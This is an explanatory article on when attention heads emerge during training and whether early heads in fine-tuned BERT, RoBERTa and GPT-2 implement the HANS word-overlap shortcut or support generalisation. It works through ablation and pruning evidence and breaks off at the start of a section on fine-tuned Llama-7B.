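# When attention heads emerge in training, and what early emergence says about shortcut features

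## Attention heads, how their emergence is dated, and what a shortcut is

Attention heads move information between tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model takes as input. They are parts of the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, and even a small transformer usually has a hundred or more heads. Heads start out random, but during training some develop recognisable functions, such as attending to the previous word or finding an earlier copy of the current one. Different functions appear at different times, and researchers who save copies of a model during training can tell, within limits, when a given function appeared.

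The timing is interesting because networks often learn simple rules first, and some of these rules work on the training data but fail elsewhere. If early heads were the ones that implemented these rules, the time a head emerged would be an easy-to-check warning sign. But later, more general computation may also depend on an early head, in which case removing it would harm the model.

### What a head computes

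A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the "residual stream". It begins as the token's embedding (a learned vector for that token), and every layer adds its output to it. A typical layer has several attention heads that run in parallel, followed by a feed-forward layer that processes each position separately, so only the heads move information from one position to another.

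Each head has four learned matrices. Three of them turn the stream *x* at position *i* into a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i$$

The head compares the query at position *i* with the key at every position *j* it can see, and turns the results into attention weights:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

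Here *d* is the length of the query and key vectors. (Elhage and colleagues leave out the division by √d, which most implementations include.) The formula is the softmax function, which converts any list of scores into positive weights that sum to one: scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head then averages the values with these weights, multiplies by its fourth matrix, and adds the result to the stream at position *i*:

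$$h_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$$

In GPT models, which predict the next token, *j* runs only over the current and earlier positions. In BERT, an older model that fills in masked words, *j* runs over the whole input.

A head's query and key matrices determine where it attends, and its value and output matrices determine what it copies from there. These computations are separate, and much confusion about attention comes from drawing conclusions about one by looking at the other.

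### Two heads in sequence

A head in a later layer reads a stream that earlier heads have already written to. Elhage and colleagues call this "composition". If the earlier head's output enters through the later head's query or key, it changes where the later head attends. If it enters through the value, it changes only what the later head copies, and the pair then acts much like a single head with a longer reach.

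The best-understood example is the induction head, which continues repeated patterns. If A B appeared earlier in the text and A appears again, the head promotes B as the next token. After the four tokens "blue door and blue", for instance, it promotes "door".

At each position, a head in the first layer attends to the previous token and copies its identity forward. The stream at position 2 then holds "door" with a record that "blue" came just before. The stream at position 3 holds "and" with a record of "door". In the second layer, the induction head forms its query at position 4 from the current token, "blue", and its keys from the records of previous tokens. Only the key at position 2 matches "blue", so the head attends there. The value at that position carries "door", and the head's output raises the logit of "door", which is the token's raw score before the model converts scores to probabilities.

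An ordinary one-layer model cannot do this in the same way. As Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) point out in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, a head scores a position using only the stream at the current position and the stream at the position being scored. Without a head in an earlier layer, the stream at "door" contains no trace of "blue". Olsson and colleagues tested this by changing the architecture to make each key a learned blend of the current token's key and the previous token's. With this change, one-layer models acquired the improvement in prediction over long contexts that they otherwise lack.

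Trained heads largely follow the textbook account. In a comment published alongside that paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research replaced the attention scores in two-layer models with idealised ones and measured how much of each head's effect on the loss they recovered, relative to removing the head. For the first-layer head, exact previous-token attention recovered 99% of the effect. For the induction head, attending to exact matches and to the first token recovered about 65%, and allowing matches on two preceding tokens recovered another 10%. These rules leave about a quarter of the induction head's effect unexplained.

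### Putting a date on a head

To date a head, a researcher needs saved checkpoints, a score for the behaviour in question, and a rule for deciding when the score has risen. For induction heads the usual score is the prefix-matching score. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, compute it by giving the model a random sequence of *n* tokens twice in a row and averaging one particular attention weight over the second copy:

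$$\text{PS} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} A_{i,\; i-(n-1)}$$

Position *i* − *n* holds the same token in the first copy, so an induction head should attend to the position right after it, *i* − (*n* − 1). The tokens are random so that a head gets no help from having learned which words tend to follow which.

Suppose *n* is 3 and the sequence is "lamp seven frog lamp seven frog". An invented head has these attention weights in the second copy:

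| Attending from | 1 lamp | 2 seven | 3 frog | 4 lamp | 5 seven | 6 frog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 lamp | 0.10 | **0.80** | 0.05 | 0.05 | – | – |
| 5 seven | 0.15 | 0.05 | **0.70** | 0.05 | 0.05 | – |
| 6 frog | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | **0.60** | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The score is the mean of the three bold entries, 0.70. A head that spread its attention evenly would score 0.21 here because there are few tokens to attend to. With the usual *n* of 50, it would score only about 0.014, but even attention still scores high in models with very short contexts. Aoyama and colleagues simulated random attention and found that a model with a context of four tokens would need a weight of 0.72 to count as above chance at the 1% level.

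The score covers only half of the definition of an induction head. Olsson and colleagues also require the head to copy, meaning its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to. Aoyama and colleagues check this with a second measure, the head's direct contribution to the correct token's logit, which excludes its effects through later layers. In their runs, the two measures rose together.

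Researchers have to choose a rule for reading a head's emergence date off its curve. For example, a head might score 0.02, 0.03, 0.12, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.63 at checkpoints spaced evenly from 10 million to 60 million training tokens. A threshold of 0.3, the kind of rule that Aoyama and Wilcox used in earlier work, dates the head to 40 million tokens. Chen and colleagues (2024) used the steepest slope, which falls between 30 and 40 million. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider fit three straight segments (flat, steep, flat) and take the first joint, which is at 27.5 million here. None of these rules is wrong, but a comparison between two heads means little unless both dates come from the same rule.

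Checkpoint spacing sets a harder limit on how precisely emergence can be dated. Aoyama and colleagues saved 30 checkpoints over a billion tokens, most densely at the start. Olsson and colleagues had 200 per small model but only 14 or 15 per large one, and they concede that with so few checkpoints, two changes occurring in the same interval is weaker evidence that they are linked. Some public models can't be used to date induction heads because their checkpoints start too late. OLMo's first checkpoint comes after about 4 billion tokens, by which time induction heads have probably formed.

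Which of two training runs develops induction heads first can depend on whether training is measured in weight updates or tokens. Aoyama and colleagues found that with smaller batches, induction heads appear after more updates but fewer tokens. A head can also emerge slightly before the ability it supports. In their example run, the model's accuracy at completing repeated pairs rose slightly later than the attention score, because a prediction counts as correct only once the model ranks the right token above all others.

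### Finding out what depends on a head

A suggestive attention pattern does not prove that the model uses the head. Attention weights multiply value vectors, so heavy attention to a position moves almost no information if the value vector there is close to zero. Heads often attend to such a position when they have nothing to move. An induction head that finds no match, for instance, attends to the first token, which has almost no effect. Elhage and colleagues therefore plot attention scaled by the length of the value vector. This scaling accounts for small value vectors, but an induction head's pattern still doesn't show the previous-token head it relies on.

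Ablation is the more direct test. It involves removing the head's contribution, running the model again, and checking what gets worse. The simplest method sets the head's output to zero. But zero may be far from anything the head normally produces, so later layers may fail only because their input is unusual. Mean ablation instead replaces the output with its average over many examples, which removes the information specific to the current input and keeps the head's typical contribution.

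The result also depends on what the experimenter holds fixed. For their main results, Olsson and colleagues recorded every attention pattern in a first run, then zeroed one head in a second run while keeping all patterns as recorded. This isolates what the head contributes to the content that later heads copy. It would also hide the dependence described above, because an induction head would keep attending to the right place even after the previous-token head it relies on was zeroed. A test of whether later heads build on an early one should therefore let the patterns change.

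Ablation can make an attention head look more or less important than it is. Olsson and colleagues note that removing a head may shift the input to a feed-forward layer and break it, even if the head had no meaningful role. They also note that a mechanism that relies on two heads may still work tolerably with one of them gone. Ablating either head alone would then make it look useless, and only removing both would reveal the dependence. A small effect from a single ablation is therefore weak evidence that a head does not matter. Olsson and colleagues raise both problems as possibilities and do not measure how often they occur.

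Pruning works on many components at once. In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) prune a fine-tuned model, which is a pretrained model trained further on one task. They attach a switch to every head and every feed-forward layer, let the switches take values between 0 and 1, and adjust them by gradient descent. The training objective keeps the pruned model's predictions close to the full model's, while a penalty pushes the share of removed components towards a target. They then round each switch to on or off and mean-ablate the components that are off. The model's weights stay frozen, so the search can only select among existing components. They prune whole heads because pruning individual weights is flexible enough to produce a subnetwork that behaves quite differently from the original model.

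The search keeps a set of parts sufficient to imitate the model on the data used for the search. The full model may rely on a different set, and a search over familiar examples may drop heads that matter only on unfamiliar ones. If two heads are interchangeable, one run may keep the first and the next run the second, so Bhaskar and colleagues repeat the search with different random seeds. If every run keeps a head, the search could not easily replace it.

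### Shortcuts, and three meanings of "early"

Bhaskar and colleagues work mainly on natural language inference, where a model receives two sentences and must judge whether the first entails the second. Consider this pair, from a test set called HANS that McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen introduced in 2019:

*The doctor advised the president.*
*The president advised the doctor.*

The sentences share every word, but the first does not entail the second. Word overlap is a shallow feature, a property of the input that a model can compute in few steps. Working out who advised whom takes more steps. In the training data for this task, high overlap often goes with entailment. For example, "The doctor advised the president in May" entails "The doctor advised the president". A model that answers "entailed" whenever the words match will therefore have high in-distribution accuracy, meaning accuracy on new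 examples of the same kind. Its out-of-distribution accuracy, on pairs where the words match but the first sentence does not entail the second, will be close to zero. A score so far below the 50% expected from a coin toss is a sign that the model is following the word-overlap rule.

A shortcut is a shallow feature that predicts the label on the training distribution but fails when the distribution changes. Whether a feature is a shortcut also depends on how the model uses it. Word overlap is a real property of the two sentences, and a model that compares the doctor's role in each could well begin by finding where "doctor" occurs in both. Overlap becomes a shortcut when the model predicts the label from it without comparing the roles.

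In this literature, "early" can mean that a head emerges early in training, sits in a low layer near the input, or computes something simple. These properties often don't occur together. The nine heads in fine-tuned BERT that Bhaskar and colleagues call the heuristic core were all in place before the model generalised, yet they lie in layers 2 to 4 and 8 to 10 of a twelve-layer network. Induction heads form early in pretraining, but Olsson and colleagues found them in the last layer of small attention-only models, and mostly in the first half of models with 24 and 40 layers. The rule induction heads follow is short to state, but it takes two heads in sequence and works on random tokens, so it is hard to describe as a superficial pattern learned from the training text. Below, "early" on its own refers to training time. The starting point also matters, because a head present at the first fine-tuning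 checkpoint may have formed long before, in pretraining.

Ablation can test whether an early head is a shortcut, a building block for later heads, or both. If the head serves only a shortcut, removing it from the finished model should lower in-distribution accuracy or leave it much the same, while out-of-distribution accuracy holds steady or improves. If later heads build on its output, removing it should lower out-of-distribution accuracy. A head could also have carried the shortcut at one checkpoint and supplied the general solution at a later one, with its own behaviour hardly changing.

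## Fine-tuned BERT: nine early heads and the word-overlap shortcut

BERT models that differ only in the randomness of their fine-tuning score almost the same on ordinary test pairs, but very differently on pairs where the word-overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer. Within a single fine-tuning run, in-distribution accuracy levels off early, and out-of-distribution accuracy climbs much later. Bhaskar and colleagues analyzed one such model to find which heads were responsible for each stage. Their nine-head result is the most direct evidence on whether early heads in a fine-tuned model are shortcuts or building blocks.

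### HANS and the hundred BERTs

Most of this work uses MNLI, a set of about 393,000 sentence pairs written by crowdworkers. The model labels each pair, a premise and a hypothesis, as "entailment", "neutral" or "contradiction". McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models did well on MNLI by following three rules of thumb, and they built HANS to test for them.

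| Rule | What the rule assumes | A pair on which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise entails any hypothesis made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. → The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken stretch of itself | The doctor near the actor danced. → The actor danced. |
| Constituent | A premise entails any complete phrase or clause inside it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. → The artist slept. |

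MNLI's training data favors these rules. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs that support the lexical overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not, so a model can handle those pairs with another crude rule (negation means contradiction) and still keep the overlap rule.

HANS has 30,000 pairs, which a program generated from templates. The rule under test gives the right answer for half of them and the wrong answer for the other half. "Neutral" and "contradiction" both count as "non-entailment". Almost any noun in the vocabulary can act on any other, so knowing that students read books, and not the reverse, doesn't help a model. A model that follows the rules will score close to 100% on the first half and close to 0% on the second, which is roughly what BERT did. It scored 0% on subject-object swaps, such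 as the doctor-and-president pair in the previous section, although other researchers had already shown that BERT could tell subjects from objects well enough to get verb agreement right.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT 100 times on MNLI. Only the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples changed between runs. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, and on average any two of them gave the same answer to 93.1% of the sentence pairs. On subject-object swaps, their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, with a mean of 19%. On pairs with a clause under "if" or "unless", it ranged from 14% to 70%. Every model did badly on some constructions, such as passives, where none scored above 4%.

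These runs may have settled into separate solutions. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a result by Juneja and colleagues, who found that the models that did well on overlap pairs lie in a different basin of the loss (a low region of the training objective) from the models that did badly. This difference between finished models does not show whether a single model also contains two rival solutions during training and ends up with one of them.

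### Why the improvement comes late

McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned BERT for three epochs, or passes through the training data. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, fine-tuned it for 20. BERT's accuracy on MNLI levelled off at around the third epoch, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until around the tenth. With longer fine-tuning, BERT averaged 62.5% across all of HANS, compared with 53.8% in earlier published work. A model that always follows the rules would get 50%.

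Their explanation is that MNLI contains a few pairs like those in HANS, and the model takes a long time to learn them. They counted 727 non-entailment pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. (This is more than the 261 above, presumably because the two groups matched words differently.) To test this, they sorted the non-entailment pairs by word overlap and removed those with the most overlap before fine-tuning. When the removals reached 6.4%, most pretrained models fell to about chance on HANS, whereas removing the same number of random examples did no harm. The training curves are consistent with this explanation, since the loss on high-overlap counterexamples took more than 15 epochs to get near zero, far longer than the average loss.

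Tu and colleagues found a weaker version of the same pattern in paraphrase detection. The training set is QQP, about 364,000 pairs of questions from the website Quora, and the shortcut is to call two questions paraphrases if they use the same words. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) provides the matching test set. A program swaps words or phrases of the same type within a sentence and keeps the result only if a language model scores it as fluent. Human raters then correct and label the pairs. In one pair, the first question is whether a bad person can become good, and the second is whether a good person can become bad. BERT trained on QQP scored over 90% on QQP but 33% on PAWS-QQP, the Quora part of PAWS. About 31% of the pairs in PAWS-QQP are paraphrases, so a model would score almost as well by answering "paraphrase" every time.

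Longer fine-tuning raised that score only to 36.1% in Tu and colleagues' runs. QQP has just 247 counterexamples of this kind, and PAWS pairs are harder than HANS pairs, with sentences averaging 20.7 words rather than 9.2. Even with direct training on nearly 12,000 PAWS pairs, 90% was hard to reach, while models trained on the same number of HANS pairs quickly reached 100%.

These results identify the data behind the late rise. They don't show what changes inside the network, including whether the model drops its shortcut or adds something to it.

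### Competing subnetworks or a heuristic core

The idea that the model drops its shortcut comes from research on grokking, in which a small network gets every training example right, stays at chance on new examples for a long time, and then suddenly gets those right too. Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, studied grokking on a problem called sparse parity. The input is 40 numbers, each 1 or −1, and the label is the product of three of them. The network has to work out from 1,000 examples which three matter. If those three positions hold −1, 1 and −1, the label is 1, whatever the other 37 contain.

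Merrill and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons. At each point in training, they removed the neurons with the smallest incoming weights and looked for the smallest set that still gave the same prediction as the full network on every input. The size of this set fell by orders of magnitude when the network began to generalise. In five runs, the final sets had 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 neurons. A network would need eight if each neuron detected one of the 2³ = 8 combinations of the three relevant inputs, and the researchers worked out a way to solve the task with six.

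The neurons in the final set had been nearly inactive while the network was memorising. Shortly before the jump in test accuracy, their weights grew fast and the weights of the other neurons shrank. Merrill and colleagues concluded that a large subnetwork that generalises badly competes with a small, mostly separate one that generalises well, and that the small one eventually dominates. They attributed the shrinking to weight decay, a penalty on large weights that reduces the weights of neurons the network doesn't need.

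Bhaskar and colleagues asked whether BERT's late rise on HANS works the same way. If it does, the subnetworks that generalise and those that don't should share few heads, and the number of components needed to reproduce the model's behaviour should fall when generalisation begins. The alternative, which they later called a heuristic core, is that the model keeps its early heads and adds others that use them. In that case the two kinds of subnetwork should share heads, and the number of components needed should rise.

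### Pruning one model many times

Bhaskar and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MNLI for five epochs, or 61,360 updates, and saved a checkpoint every 500. The model has 144 attention heads and 12 feed-forward layers. The value *z* of each component's switch comes from a random draw *u* between 0 and 1 and a learned number α:

$$s = \sigma\left(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{u}{1-u} + \log\alpha\right), \qquad z = \min\bigl(1,\ \max(0,\ 1.2s - 0.1)\bigr)$$

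Here σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and 1/β is fixed at 2/3. Multiplying by 1.2 and subtracting 0.1 stretches the range to between −0.1 and 1.1. Clipping then sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, so many switches are exactly 0 or 1. For example, with log α = 3 and *u* = 0.5, *s* is 0.95 and the stretched value is 1.04, so the switch is fully on. Because of the random draws, the search tries components both on and off, and different seeds can produce different subnetworks.

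The penalty that steers the share of removed components (the sparsity, ρ) towards its target τ is

$$\lambda_1(\rho - \tau) + \lambda_2(\rho - \tau)^2$$

The search adjusts the two λ values to increase the penalty whenever ρ is off target. Changing the learning rate by a factor of three was enough to make the procedure unstable.

They ran this search 12 times at 50% sparsity and 12 times at 70%, varying the pruning seed. Unlike the hundred BERTs, these subnetworks all come from one fine-tuning run and one set of weights.

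At 50% sparsity, every subnetwork stayed within about three points of the full model on MNLI. On the HANS pairs with a clause under "if", they ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%. A subnetwork that did well on one kind of pair could do badly on another:

| | Subject-object swap | Clause under "if" |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 86.7% | 33.0% |
| Subnetwork 5 | 19.5% | 50.2% |
| Subnetwork 8 | 41.4% | 18.0% |

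Subnetwork 5 beat the full model by 17 points on the "if" pairs, so some of the parts it lacks must have pushed the full model towards the wrong answer there. On subject-object swaps, both subnetworks lost most of the full model's ability.

At 70% sparsity, accuracy on MNLI was still 74–76%, but almost none of the subnetworks generalised to any of the difficult HANS pairs. The search is designed to find subnetworks that match the full model on MNLI, as the instructions in the *Heuristic Core* code repository confirm. Counterexamples to the overlap rule are very rare in MNLI, so removing the components needed to handle them has little effect on that match.

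The more informative result is that nine heads survived in all 24 subnetworks, including those that followed the shortcut almost perfectly. Bhaskar and colleagues point out that 12 random selections of 30% of the heads would share only 0.00008 heads on average (144 × 0.3¹²). This is a weak baseline, because 12 searches with the same objective on the same model should agree far more than random selections do. Still, the overlap is evidence that the shortcut and generalising subnetworks are not separate. Heads that often survived at 70% sparsity also tended to survive at 50%, with a rank correlation of 0.82, so the subnetworks that partly generalise look like the shortcut subnetworks with heads added.

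The search could have removed feed-forward layers but never did, so the subnetworks share all of them as well as the nine heads. Bhaskar and colleagues' analysis of attention does not cover what the feed-forward layers contribute.

Only four of the nine heads show the word-overlap pattern, attending from a word in one sentence to the same word in the other. Other heads in the low layers attend to the previous or next token. The heads in the higher layers are harder to interpret and often attend to the separator, the special token that marks the boundary between the sentences. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that these higher-layer heads may be gathering information from the whole input, but they did not test this.

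The evidence that the heads emerge early is also limited. Bhaskar and colleagues pruned the last checkpoint before HANS accuracy began to rise and found the same nine heads in the resulting subnetworks, but this does not show when the heads emerged. They could have formed only 500 updates earlier, or BERT could have had them before fine-tuning. The second possibility is plausible because pretrained GPT-2 has heads that attend to repeated tokens (*The Anxiety of Influence*, 2026).

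### Whether the model shrinks or grows

Bhaskar and colleagues define effective size as the size of the smallest subnetwork whose accuracy on a given dataset is within three percentage points of the full model's. They pruned checkpoints from throughout fine-tuning to a range of sparsities in steps of 5%, averaged the accuracies over three seeds, and took the sparsest subnetwork within that margin.

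Effective size rose steeply on HANS as the model began to generalise. It also rose on an equal mix of HANS and MNLI, but stayed roughly flat on MNLI alone. The heuristic-core account predicts this pattern, which is the opposite of what happened in the parity network.

Part of the rise on HANS, however, follows from the definition. Before the model generalises, it scores close to zero on the difficult pairs, and so does any subnetwork that always answers "entailed". A very small subnetwork can therefore come within three points of the full model. Merrill and colleagues used a stricter measure, which required the pruned network to give the same prediction as the full one on every input. With the looser measure, the parity network would probably have appeared to grow as well, because a few neurons could match its chance performance on new examples before the jump, while six or eight are needed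 afterwards.

The HANS figures are also upper bounds, because the search never uses HANS pairs to decide which components to keep. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) applies a similar method to a different task, but trains the switches on the generalisation data. Bhaskar and colleagues found no subnetwork above 30% sparsity that generalised as well as the full model, but a search guided by HANS might find one.

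The flat curve on MNLI is better evidence because the full model's accuracy there is high and stable throughout. If a small general solution had replaced a larger shortcut, fewer components should have been enough to match the full model on ordinary pairs, but that didn't happen. Together with the shared heads, this is a good reason to reject the competing-subnetworks account for this model, even without the HANS curve.

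### Removing the core heads

To see what depends on the nine heads, Bhaskar and colleagues removed each one separately from the full model, then removed three together. In the table below, L4.H0 means head 0 in layer 4, and all figures are percentages. One "preposition" pair is "The tourist by the manager saw the artists" and "The artists saw the manager", where the first sentence does not entail the second. The "verb" pairs put a clause under a verb such as "believed".

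| Removed | MNLI | Swap | Preposition | "If" | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.3 | 86.7 | 73.5 | 33.0 | 33.4 |
| Average head outside the core | 83.2 | 86.2 | 73.1 | 33.5 | 34.1 |
| L2.H3 | 83.2 | 79.3 | 72.3 | 28.8 | 28.9 |
| L2.H5 | 83.4 | 70.3 | 58.6 | 28.5 | 23.6 |
| L3.H7 | 83.5 | 68.6 | 60.2 | 28.2 | 23.0 |
| L3.H11 | 83.5 | 81.8 | 70.1 | 31.0 | 32.9 |
| L4.H0 | 82.9 | 45.4 | 41.8 | 21.2 | 12.7 |
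| L8.H2 | 83.7 | 84.5 | 69.5 | 31.6 | 27.5 |
| L8.H11 | 81.0 | 88.3 | 76.5 | 37.6 | 34.1 |
| L9.H9 | 83.4 | 87.7 | 74.2 | 36.1 | 32.4 |
| L10.H10 | 81.5 | 84.7 | 72.2 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| L2.H5, L3.H7 and L4.H0 | 80.4 | 3.6 | 11.1 | 20.1 | 4.7 |

Removing L4.H0 alone cuts accuracy on subject-object swaps from 86.7% to 45.4% and hardly affects MNLI accuracy. Removing L2.H5 and L3.H7 as well cuts swap accuracy to 3.6%, while MNLI accuracy falls by only 2.9 points. The full model cannot generalise without these three heads, although they are also present in subnetworks that cannot generalise at all.

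With these three heads removed, the model scores 3.6%, so it answers "entailed" for more than 96% of the swapped pairs. If the heads had been its only source of information about shared words, removing them should have made it give that answer less often. The model must have another way to use the shortcut, and the information from these heads helps it avoid doing so. This fits the previous section's suggestion that finding "doctor" in both sentences is a first step towards comparing the doctor's role in each.

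L8.H11 behaves differently. Removing it lowers the MNLI score by 2.3 points, more than removing any other single head, and raises all four HANS scores by 0.7 to 4.6 points. We would expect this pattern from a shortcut head, though the gains are small. Removing L10.H10 has mixed effects. The "if" pairs improve by 8.1 points and the verb pairs by about 5, but swaps and preposition pairs get slightly worse. The core therefore contains at least two kinds of head, and its name accurately describes only some of them.

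Bhaskar and colleagues also say that the drops are superadditive, meaning that removing several heads together lowers accuracy by more than the sum of the drops from removing each alone. They take this as a sign that heads outside the core rely on it. The comparison below uses the table to check whether the drops are superadditive. Percentage points can mislead here because accuracy cannot fall below zero. On the verb pairs, the three single drops sum to 40.9 points, but the full model's accuracy was only 33.4%. The comparison therefore also uses log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the accuracy, because log-odds have no lower limit.

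| HANS pairs | Sum of single drops (points) | Joint drop (points) | Sum of single drops (log-odds) | Joint drop (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | 75.8 | 83.1 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| Preposition | 59.9 | 62.4 | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| "If" | 21.1 | 12.9 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Verb | 40.9 | 28.7 | 2.2 | 2.3 |

The claim of superadditivity holds for subject-object swaps on both scales. For the preposition pairs, the excess of 2.5 points could be sampling noise, since the test has only 1,000 pairs. The verb pairs are about additive in log-odds, and for the "if" pairs the joint drop is clearly smaller than the sum of the separate drops. "Superadditive" therefore fairly describes one of the four results, perhaps two.

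Even there, it doesn't show that later heads read from the core. Three heads that do similar work and can partly replace one another would produce the same pattern. Combining pruning with ablation gives a stronger argument. The core heads are not enough for generalisation, but at least three of them are necessary, so generalisation must also need something else in the model. That other part may take the core's output as input, or it and the core may send separate signals to the final classifier. To find out which, one would have to remove a core head's output from the input of particular later heads and leave it in place everywhere else. Bhaskar and colleagues did not trace such connections, and they say in their limitations that they did not look for circuits.

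The comparison with the 135 heads outside the core could also be better, because an average over them can hide a few that matter a great deal. If generalisation depends on additional heads, some of those 135 should matter. Other heads in layers 2 to 4 would have been a fairer control for L2.H5, L3.H7 and L4.H0. The measured effects can also depend on where the ablation is applied. In GPT-2 small, *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares removing a head's output before the layer's output projection, which mixes the heads together, with naively intervening after it. The two sets of effects had a correlation of only 0.057 across all 144 heads.

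The model fine-tuned on QQP gives some independent support. Eight heads appeared in all of its subnetworks, and five of them are also in the MNLI core. L4.H0 again has the largest effect. Removing it lowers accuracy on the non-paraphrase pairs in PAWS-QQP from 14.8% to 3.3%, and lowers QQP accuracy by one point.

### How much the model generalises

"Generalises" overstates some of these results. The full model gets about 33% on the "if" and verb pairs and 14.8% on the difficult PAWS-QQP pairs. Random guessing would get 50%, so the model still gives the shortcut's answer on most of those pairs. HANS has 15 subcases in which the rules fail, and Bhaskar and colleagues concentrate on the four where the model does best. On most of the others it never improves much. The building-block interpretation is therefore strongest for subject-object swaps and preposition pairs, where the model learns to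 get most answers right.

This is also only one fine-tuned model, and an unusual one. It scores 86.7% on swaps, far above the best of the hundred BERTs, probably because it trained for five epochs instead of three. On the "if" pairs it scores 33.0%, below the hundred BERTs' average of 41%. A model that learned a different solution might have a different core, or its core heads might matter less.

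McCoy and colleagues expected their hundred models to vary even more if BERT's pretraining were repeated from scratch. The 2025 paper *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* reports that heads attending to the previous token developed on a regular schedule across several pretraining runs of small Pythia models, but their locations in the network were less regular. A label like L4.H0 may therefore mean nothing outside this particular BERT.

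### RoBERTa, GPT-2 and larger models

Bhaskar and colleagues repeated the experiment on RoBERTa, which has the same basic design as BERT but was pretrained on about ten times as much text. It generalises far better, scoring 99.4% on subject-object swaps and 83.1% on the "if" pairs. Its subnetworks share 11 heads, which also appear before the model generalises. The model's effective size on HANS rises during fine-tuning.

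RoBERTa depends less on individual heads than BERT does. Removing its most important head, L6.H11, lowers accuracy by 9.6 points on swaps and 19.3 on preposition pairs, while removing L4.H0 from BERT lowers it by 41.3 and 31.7. Removing L5.H1 lowers RoBERTa's accuracy on the "if" pairs by 7.6 points and raises it on the verb pairs by 6.3. RoBERTa's subnetworks at 50% sparsity also keep much more of the ability than BERT's do, with averages between 60% and 69% on the four kinds of pair. The appendix gives no attention patterns for the 11 heads and no joint ablation, so it supports the idea of a shared core but does not show that the core computes word overlap.

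GPT-2 small fits this pattern less well. After ten epochs, it scored above 30% on only one of the difficult subcases, the "if" pairs, where it reached 47.4%, still below chance. Its subnetworks share 12 heads. Removing L1.H0 or L4.H9 lowers accuracy on the "if" pairs by 12.9 points, but removing L5.H5 raises it by 10.2.

Sparser subnetworks of GPT-2 also did better on those pairs, averaging 33.9% at 60% sparsity and 26.9% at 40%, the reverse of the trend in BERT. They did worse on two subcases where the right answer is "entailed". Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 may have learned shortcuts for spotting contradiction as well as entailment. That would fit the numbers, but they did not test it, and they leave several features of the GPT-2 results unexplained. These results are hard to count as a replication because GPT-2 barely generalises.

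They also urge caution in applying the results to models with 7 billion parameters or more, which may come to generalise in a different way. BERT-base has about 110 million parameters. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) fine-tunes a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters on MNLI and tests it on HANS, but it measures only the model's answers and does not examine its attention heads.

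As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a replication of the nine-head result in BERT or a larger model. Bhaskar and colleagues have released their code and result files but not the pruned models, so checking the result requires running the pruning again.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) studies how Pythia models copy repeated text and finds a "universal core" of heads that appear in the circuits for both common and rare tokens. Previous-token heads are overrepresented in this core, which in the 1.4-billion-parameter model includes all 25 heads with the induction pattern. But the core carries out the copying task itself, and that task involves no shortcut that these heads could support or counteract.

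*Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) amplifies heads in Gemma 3 1B that help to process certain long-distance grammatical dependencies. Multiplying their activations by 1.5 raises accuracy on HANS from 52.3% to 54.9%. An increase would be expected if syntactic heads help a model rely less on the shortcut, but this one is small, and the experiment does not test whether those heads depend on earlier heads that match words.

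## Fine-tuning other models: inherited heads, new heads and the removal of shortcut heads

Bhaskar and colleagues did not establish whether BERT's nine core heads formed during pretraining or fine-tuning. If fine-tuning mostly reuses heads from pretraining, a head's presence at the first fine-tuning checkpoint is poor evidence that the model learned it from the fine-tuning data.

Evidence from *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) suggests that BERT inherited the most important of these heads from pre-training. Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues compared each head's attention before and after fine-tuning on several language tasks and found the largest changes in the last two layers. The three heads that BERT needs for subject-object swaps are in layers 2 to 4, so they probably attended to mostly the same words before fine-tuning. This evidence is indirect, because fine-tuning can change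 what a head copies without changing where it attends.

### One circuit in four models

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, examined inheritance head by head on a task called entity tracking. A prompt lists the contents of seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q") and ends with "Box F contains the", which the model should complete with "apple". The researchers compared Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions of it, two of them trained on arithmetic. The arithmetic training, though unrelated to the box task, raised accuracy on it from 66% to 82%.

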